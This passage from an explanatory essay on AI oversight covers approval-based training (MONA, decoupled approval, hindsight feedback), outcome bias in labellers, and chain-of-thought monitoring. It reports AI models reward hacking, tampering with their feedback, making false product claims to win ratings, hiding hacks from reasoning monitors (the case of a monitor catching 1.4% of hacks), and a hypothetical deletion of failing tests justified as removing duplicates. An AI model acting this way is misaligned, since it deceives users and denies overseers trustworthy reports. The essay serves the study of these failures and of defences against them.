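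The monitor contributed little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results stayed much the same. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. As in the coding experiment, the protection came from not crediting the first step with the second step's reward.

The researchers then kept MONA's rule about credit but changed the source of the approval. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the summary's approval. The agent could no longer gain by cooperating with its own later step, but it quickly learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to the rewarded decision. Changing the nationalities again showed that the decisions depended on them. If a summary raises the frozen model's accuracy from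 70% to 90%, the summary's approval rises from 0.4 to 0.8, whatever the reason for the improvement.

This approval is an estimate of success based on a single continuation, much like Math-Shepherd's labels. The loan result suggests that such labels can bring back reward hacking in agents even when training credits each step separately.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how much an overseer should be allowed to know. The rater scored hints of nationality, while the frozen model's continuation was used to score the decision, so the two versions differed in what they measured as well as when. No one in the experiment formed an opinion after seeing a result. A rater who had seen the decisions but still scored only hints of nationality might have given the same ratings. The experiment shows that the result should not serve as the approval, but it doesn't show how much seeing the result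 would sway a conscientious judge.

### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe a spectrum of ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer forecasts how she would finish the task herself, and whether the action would help | She turns down good plans that she could not carry out |
| The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on | She turns down useful actions whose point she can't see |
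| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team, advises the overseer | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without saying that it comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward she gets | The AI may nudge her into completing a hack without noticing |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
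| The AI finishes the task in reality, and the overseer repeats the usual calculation of rewards | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer's own forecast of an action's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they say the approval in their main experiments is of this kind. The loan experiment with the frozen model shows the weakness of having someone else finish the task.

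The prediction market shows that judging a step before its result is known is not enough to prevent reward hacks. Suppose traders bet on how well a loan summary will score. Some notice that it reveals the applicant's nationality, expect a high reward and bid up the price. The overseer sees the high price and approves the summary. Her approval rewards the hack even though nobody has seen a result, because the traders forecast the measured reward, not whether the bank would want the decision made this way. An overseer who made an equally accurate forecast of the reward herself would do the same harm. Advance endorsement protects against such hacks only if the overseer approves actions because she can see why they help with the task she wants done.

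A poor simulator can be safer than a perfect one. If it leaves out a corruptible official, an AI trained on simulated results has no incentive to corrupt him. Farquhar and colleagues think this approach is better than nothing but gives up most of MONA's benefits. They left others to compare the six options in a realistic setting. Heath made a start with his learned approval in the gridworld, a much simpler setting.

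### Approval for an action the AI doesn't take

An AI may also be able to change the approval itself. For example, an assistant could get its user hooked on a game, which leads her to give it higher ratings. The most direct protection is to have a person rate each proposed action before the AI carries it out. Uesato and colleagues considered this in 2020 and called it impractical because the AI would have to wait for a person at every step. Their alternative, decoupled approval, has a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the AI draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, the supervisor rates the other, and training uses only that rating.

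Suppose an AI can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button that adds 10 to the next recorded rating, which deserves 0. It does each half the time. If the supervisor rates the action the AI takes, working gets 1 and pressing the button gets 10. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 points are equally likely to go to either action. The recorded rating is then 1 or 11 for working, an average of 6, and 0 or 10 for pressing the button, an average of 5. Working averages 1 point more, which matches the difference between the ratings the two actions deserve.

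The general proof uses the same idea. Let $k$ be the action that the supervisor rates, $\delta$ her true approval of it, and $c$ the distortion caused by the other action, the one the AI carries out. Training changes the policy $\pi$ in the direction $\nabla \log \pi(k)$, which makes $k$ more likely, in proportion to the recorded rating. The average change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big].$$

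The last term splits into two factors because the AI draws its two actions independently. The second factor is always zero, so the distortion averages to zero.

This works only if the distortion shifts every rating by the same amount. A user hooked on a game may rate suggestions of games more highly and everything else as before, in which case decoupled approval would still reward suggesting games. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic distortions break their assumption. The proof also requires a supervisor who can accurately judge an action's long-term consequences.

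The experiments tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The system records the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a different learning algorithm.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action the agent takes | 26%, 18% | 9.5, 13.4 |
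| Decoupled approval | 12%, 6% | 11.9, 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval and crediting each action only with its own approval. Agents trained this way still tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, because pushing a block immediately raised the rating for that push. Decoupling removed much of this tampering. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment does not show how well human supervisors would do.

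Farquhar and colleagues call their frozen-model approval conceptually related to this method. It also kept the agent's later behaviour out of the score, but this did not help because the score still measured the outcome.

### The case for waiting

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recommend judging after the consequences. They point out that someone who rates advice before acting on it relies on her expectations, which the advice has just influenced. Training on such ratings rewards an AI for making people optimistic. The value she expects in foresight and the value that an independent model expects are

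$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\,[U(s)],$$

where $U(s)$ is how well things can be expected to go for her if the world is in state $s$. She draws on her beliefs $b$, which the AI can change by talking to her. The independent model draws on beliefs $w$, which the AI cannot change if the developers keep the conversation from that model. Liang and colleagues use such a model to simulate the consequences of her decision, because real ones could be harmful, and collect the feedback afterwards.

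The main test used a shopping chatbot. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. Only the chatbot could see the table of features. Buying a product that failed the requirement had a utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0. The utility of buying a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one had a utility of 1. A large language model played the customer, simulated the result and compared pairs of conversations. One version of the chatbot learned from comparisons made right after the conversations, and another from comparisons made after the customer found out whether the purchase met the requirement.

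With reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, immediate feedback produced excellent ratings but an average utility of −0.71. Feedback given after simulated results produced an average utility of +0.18, or +0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the results itself, less accurately. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained on feedback after simulated results told the customer that none had it.

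Liang and colleagues then tried two finished chatbots, based on an 8-billion-parameter model and trained by a different method, on 200 people.

| | Immediate feedback | Feedback after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the product (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

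People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that a badly informed person's approval is a poor training signal. But the customer had no way to check the chatbot's claims, whereas Karnofsky's auditor could have asked for the table of features. Anyone labeling correctness with that table would also have caught the false claim about 8K resolution, without a simulated purchase. Waiting for the result has a clearer advantage when a chatbot says only true things but leaves out a drawback, because a customer who uses the product will probably discover the drawback, while an auditor would have to think to ask about it.

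Farquhar and colleagues reply that *RLHS* addresses a single-step hack, telling people what they want to hear. They say hindsight feedback can help with that but invites multi-step hacks, and they cite their loan experiment as an example. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it is safer to judge a step before its result is known and to address single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for checking an AI's work.

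Suppose the shopping chatbot also tells customers how to check a television after delivery. If raters wait until the customer has checked, the chatbot can recommend the wrong set and then direct her to a demonstration screen that displays "8K". A rater who judges the recommendation beforehand won't reward the chatbot for this trick. A simulator that reports the set's true resolution would also remove the incentive to mislead her, which is why Liang and colleagues' method works well in a shop. Few long projects have such a simulator, and Liang and colleagues concede that complex processes with many stages will need more adaptive simulations.

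Their theorem has the same limitation. If the evaluator sees the first $N$ steps of the consequences, what she hasn't seen can change her comparison by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after 50. The theorem assumes that she correctly values everything she has seen, and a staged result makes that assumption false.

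The two teams therefore disagree less about the facts than about which failure will matter more. Waiting for the result looks better if the exchange is short and the AI can't fake the result. When the AI can influence the evidence, a well-informed judgement in advance looks safer, although the direct support for this comes from a two-step task with a hack the researchers planted.

### Lucky doctors and informed labellers

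Knowing a result can distort a person's judgement even when nobody has staged the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success.

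Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their study whether the outcome should affect their ratings. Seven said that they should ignore it, but most of those seven still let it affect their ratings, and the bias was significant among them as a group. Four of the eight said that they had ignored the outcome, but all four had given higher average ratings to the successes.

This differs from hindsight bias, in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Baron and Hershey told their students the probabilities, so the students could learn nothing new about the risk from the result. They found the same bias with bets settled by a fair roulette wheel. Ratings even depended on the result of the option that somebody turned down. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice of a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300 at 15.1 if the bet would have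 lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A labeller who knows that another approach solves the problem might similarly underrate a reasonable approach that doesn't.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient made the decision. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most participants thought the outcome should count. But even the 44 people who thought it shouldn't count gave higher ratings after a success, by 0.64 standard deviations. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication and records it as successful.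 Neither the original study nor the replication had a group who rated the decision without hearing the result, so they don't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

OpenAI's and DeepMind's labellers knew the right answers. This probably does little harm when they judge a line such as 50 × 101 = 5,500, which they can check. It is more likely to bias their rating of an approach, because choosing an approach is a decision made under uncertainty. Since most solutions in OpenAI's main phase ended in a wrong answer, any such bias would probably have made labellers too harsh on reasonable attempts.

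No published study seems to have measured outcome bias in human labels on reasoning steps, and the effect found in medical cases may differ in size in mathematics. Researchers could measure it by giving the same unfinished solutions to three groups of labellers, telling the first group nothing about how each solution ended, the second that it succeeded, and the third that it failed. They should compare the groups' ratings of approaches separately from their ratings of calculations, since the bias may affect only ratings of approaches.

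There is some direct evidence about AI judges, including the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a bias called "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct. Letting a judge check the facts may not be enough to prevent bias. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges inspected the same database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One gave the work 0.99. The other, which had also received a negative and false assessment from a supposed expert, gave it 0.70 and failed it. The false cue was an opinion rather than a result, but the example shows that a judge can verify the facts and still defer to what it was told beforehand.

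Hiding results also deprives overseers of useful evidence. Baron and Hershey argue that an outcome is a fair clue when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. An AI that has thought unobserved for five hours fits that description. Developers could record each rating before revealing the result, so that the overseer would be better informed the next time she judged a similar proposal. Under MONA's rule about credit, the AI would have no incentive to stage a good result to win her over, because her later ratings would not count towards the earlier action.

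## Google's 2026 training run that penalised written shortcuts

An overseer who judges a method before seeing its result usually has to rely on the AI's own account of that method. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run that made such an account less reliable. Google had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for containing shortcuts, which were reward hacks. The model learned to mention them less but kept using them. Google uses the run to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

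The run was small and yielded no production model. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to hacking | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

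### Fewer words about hacking

The 61% fall is in the use of certain words, which could mean that the model hacked less or only that it wrote less about hacking. The features of the solutions are better evidence of what the model did, and they became more common. The last row covers only hacks, so it shows how often the model did not mention a hack, but not how many hacks there were.

The other figures make it unlikely that the 61% refers to a fall in openly admitted hacks. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, of which the model mentioned 88.8. A 61% fall would leave 34.6 mentioned hacks. Since the model still mentioned 63.6% of its hacks at the end, the total would then be about 54. That would mean hacking nearly halved while its usual signs became more common.

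If hacks instead rose by 26%, in line with those signs, 100 hacks would become 126. The model would mention 80 of them and leave out the other 46. Mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, while unmentioned ones would have quadrupled. Most of the missing words must then have another cause. Perhaps the model mentioned a hack once instead of four times, or stopped discussing hacks that it considered and rejected. These totals are rough, because a solution can look like a hack without being one.

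In a comparable Google run where the reward did not depend on the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since ordinary training can increase hacking by itself, as it did in DeepMind's coding experiment.

### Why the model changed its account more than its conduct

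Penalising written shortcuts works like an overseer refusing to endorse a method. If a model writes, "The tests use only three inputs, so I'll return those three answers", and then does so, an overseer who reads this is right to disapprove. But the model can avoid her disapproval next time either by solving the problem or by taking the same shortcut without writing it down.

Suppose a hack always passes the tests and scores 1, while an honest attempt scores 0.4 on average. A grader subtracts 0.8 whenever it detects a hack. It detects 90% of the hacks disclosed in the reasoning and 20% of the others.

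| What the model does | Reward from the tests | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks and says so | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Tries honestly | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Hacks silently | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

With the penalty, an honest attempt earns more reward than an admitted hack, but a silent hack earns the most. Switching to silent hacks is also the smallest change from what the model already does, because the program stays the same and the model only drops the sentence admitting the hack. If the grader could recognise 80% of silent hacks from the program alone, they would earn 0.36 on average, less than the honest attempt. The problem in this example is that the grader depends on the model to report its own hacks.

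Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that training against a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) mostly affects thoughts that the model had no particular need to write down. The model can leave these out with little effect on its work. A hack so complicated that the model must work it out in writing should be harder to hide.

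Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had drawn attention to this danger in 2025. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites their work for the lesson that penalising particular content in the reasoning encourages models to hide bad intentions but does not stop the bad behaviour. The same thing happened by accident in Google's run.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, deliberately produced an extreme case. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Mostly Basic Python Problems, the collection that DeepMind adapted for its coding experiment, and rewarded it for passing the visible tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. In the version they selected for study, the monitor caught 1.4% of hacks.

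The effect is sometimes smaller. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) reported two experiments at OpenAI with models about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its reasoning traces shrank drastically, some to a single filler word such as "Weasel". They penalised the other model for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Its reasoning became slightly less informative in only one of 13 evaluations, the one with impossible coding tasks. The researchers suspect this effect was small because the topics seldom came up in training.

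### Proofs, stated methods and proposed actions

In mathematics, the written steps are often the product. If a model guesses a theorem's proof from a half-remembered textbook and then writes out a valid argument, a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't need to know how the model found the proof. A correctness label that applies only to the text is therefore still accurate when the model's actual method differs from the stated one.

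The label gives less information about how the model got its answer. Guan and colleagues built a test from problems that have only a few known routes to the answer. In one, a muon, a short-lived particle, travels 1,000 metres in the laboratory and lives for 2 microseconds on average. Dividing the distance by the lifetime gives 500 million metres per second, faster than light. To get the right speed, about 257 million metres per second, a solver has to account for moving clocks running slow. If a trace reaches that speed without any sign of relativity, the model has almost certainly left out part of its method.

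A labeller who looks only for false statements may pass such a trace, because an omission is not a false statement. Training on those labels could teach a model to delete doubtful lines instead of correcting them. In DeepMind's baker problem, where two mistakes cancelled, the model could have avoided both bad labels by writing only that the shortfall was 55 crates. Graders can prevent this by requiring a complete argument. They have less protection against a line such as "I checked this for every case up to 1,000", because they can't confirm from the written mathematics what the model did.

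Penalising written shortcuts is a much bigger problem for human endorsement of stated reasoning. In a review that excludes trials that lost more than 20% of their participants, an AI might defend that limit by writing that trials with many dropouts are unreliable. This is true, and an overseer would approve the method. But the AI might have chosen 20% because it removes the trials that found no benefit. If training had punished the AI for saying so, the trace would omit the real reason, and the overseer would have endorsed a method that the AI did not use. Her approval could be worthless as a judgement of the AI's conduct even if it was well informed and given before any result was known.

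Researchers can detect some of these hidden reasons by changing one thing and watching the behaviour, as DeepMind did when it swapped the nationalities on loan applications. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses among four answers and so picks D 25% of the time. When a hint says that a professor chose D, the model picks it 85% of the time. As long as the hint never puts the model off D, the share of the D answers that it must have caused is at least

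$$\frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.85} \approx 71\%.$$

A monitor that reads the reasoning should therefore find signs of the hint's influence in at least 71% of those answers. If it finds them in only 30%, the traces leave out the influence or the monitor is missing it. The method works only for influences that somebody has thought to test.

A proposed action is harder to misrepresent, because the overseer can examine the action itself. Karnofsky's auditor can approve a request for a mirror quote without seeing the five hours of brainstorming behind it. But some actions look acceptable only because of the reason given for them. Suppose an AI asks to delete 40 test files and explains that they are duplicates. If they are really the tests that its program fails, an auditor who relies on the explanation will approve the deletion unless she opens the files. Endorsing actions in advance is therefore safest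 when the overseer can check the facts herself.

An auditor would still lose valuable evidence if the reasoning became unreliable. Guan and colleagues found that monitors that saw only a model's actions and final answers did much worse than monitors that saw only its reasoning. Unlike an auditor, these monitors judged finished work and couldn't question the model or refuse an action. Even so, the result suggests that people who judge actions without seeing the reasoning will miss a lot.

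### Reasoning that nobody trains on

Guan and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace is useful as long as a monitor can predict from it whether the model will do something harmful, even if, as Uesato and colleagues warned, the trace doesn't fully represent the model's internal reasoning. They add that if no reward depends on the trace's content, training gives the model no incentive to omit or disguise the relevant parts. Writing a plan down may even help the model earn the reward.

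Evidence from two large reinforcement learning runs, for early versions of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, is fairly encouraging. Monitors became better at predicting behaviour near the start and then mostly stayed at that level, though their performance dipped considerably midway through the Codex run. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has also said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the agents involved in the 2026 Hugging Face break-in if it had been running.

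Accidentally exposing a model's reasoning to graders on a small scale may do little damage. In 2026, OpenAI found that some of its automated graders had access to the reasoning of the models they scored, including in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Its investigation found no clear effect on the graders' scores or on how easy the models were to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

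The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts shown to such a grader, that is only 15 in every million attempts overall. The grader could teach the model to stop mentioning it without visibly changing an average score. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. Anthropic's exposure was wider, since its reward had access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. But in its post on those accidents, Redwood guesses that they are not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

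A model's reasoning can be misleading even when training does not reward the reasoning directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that, when training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, some models hacked while their reasoning traces described solving the problem. The original model may have tended to write honest-looking solutions, so the penalty preserved the appearance of the reasoning while the rewarded behaviour changed.

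Newer models may also depend less on written reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' and that it could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. TNW (2026) reported that the difficulty appeared when the model tried to evade oversight. Google also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, but described its reasoning as still legible and informative.

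The argument against training on a model's reasoning creates a difficulty for process supervision. A developer can reward the steps of a proof because the proof is what she wants. But if she rewards a model's private reasoning for describing methods she likes, she weakens her best evidence of which methods the model uses.

Anwar and colleagues offer a partial way round this. Their training rewards reasoning for being informative about the output, without asking whether anyone approves of either. For each problem, the model writes $n$ traces, each followed by an output. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after trace $k$, and $L_i$ is the length of output $i$, the reward for trace $i$ is

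$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in})/n}.$$

Suppose a cheating program has a probability of 0.8 after a trace that plans it and 0.05 after each of three honest traces. The first trace earns a positive reward because 0.8 is above the average of about 0.24. If all four traces contain the same bland remarks, the program is equally likely after each and the reward is zero. Another constraint limits how much the outputs that follow a given trace can change, to discourage the model from inventing a private code.

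When the researchers applied this to the model that had learned to evade its monitor, the share of hacks caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.
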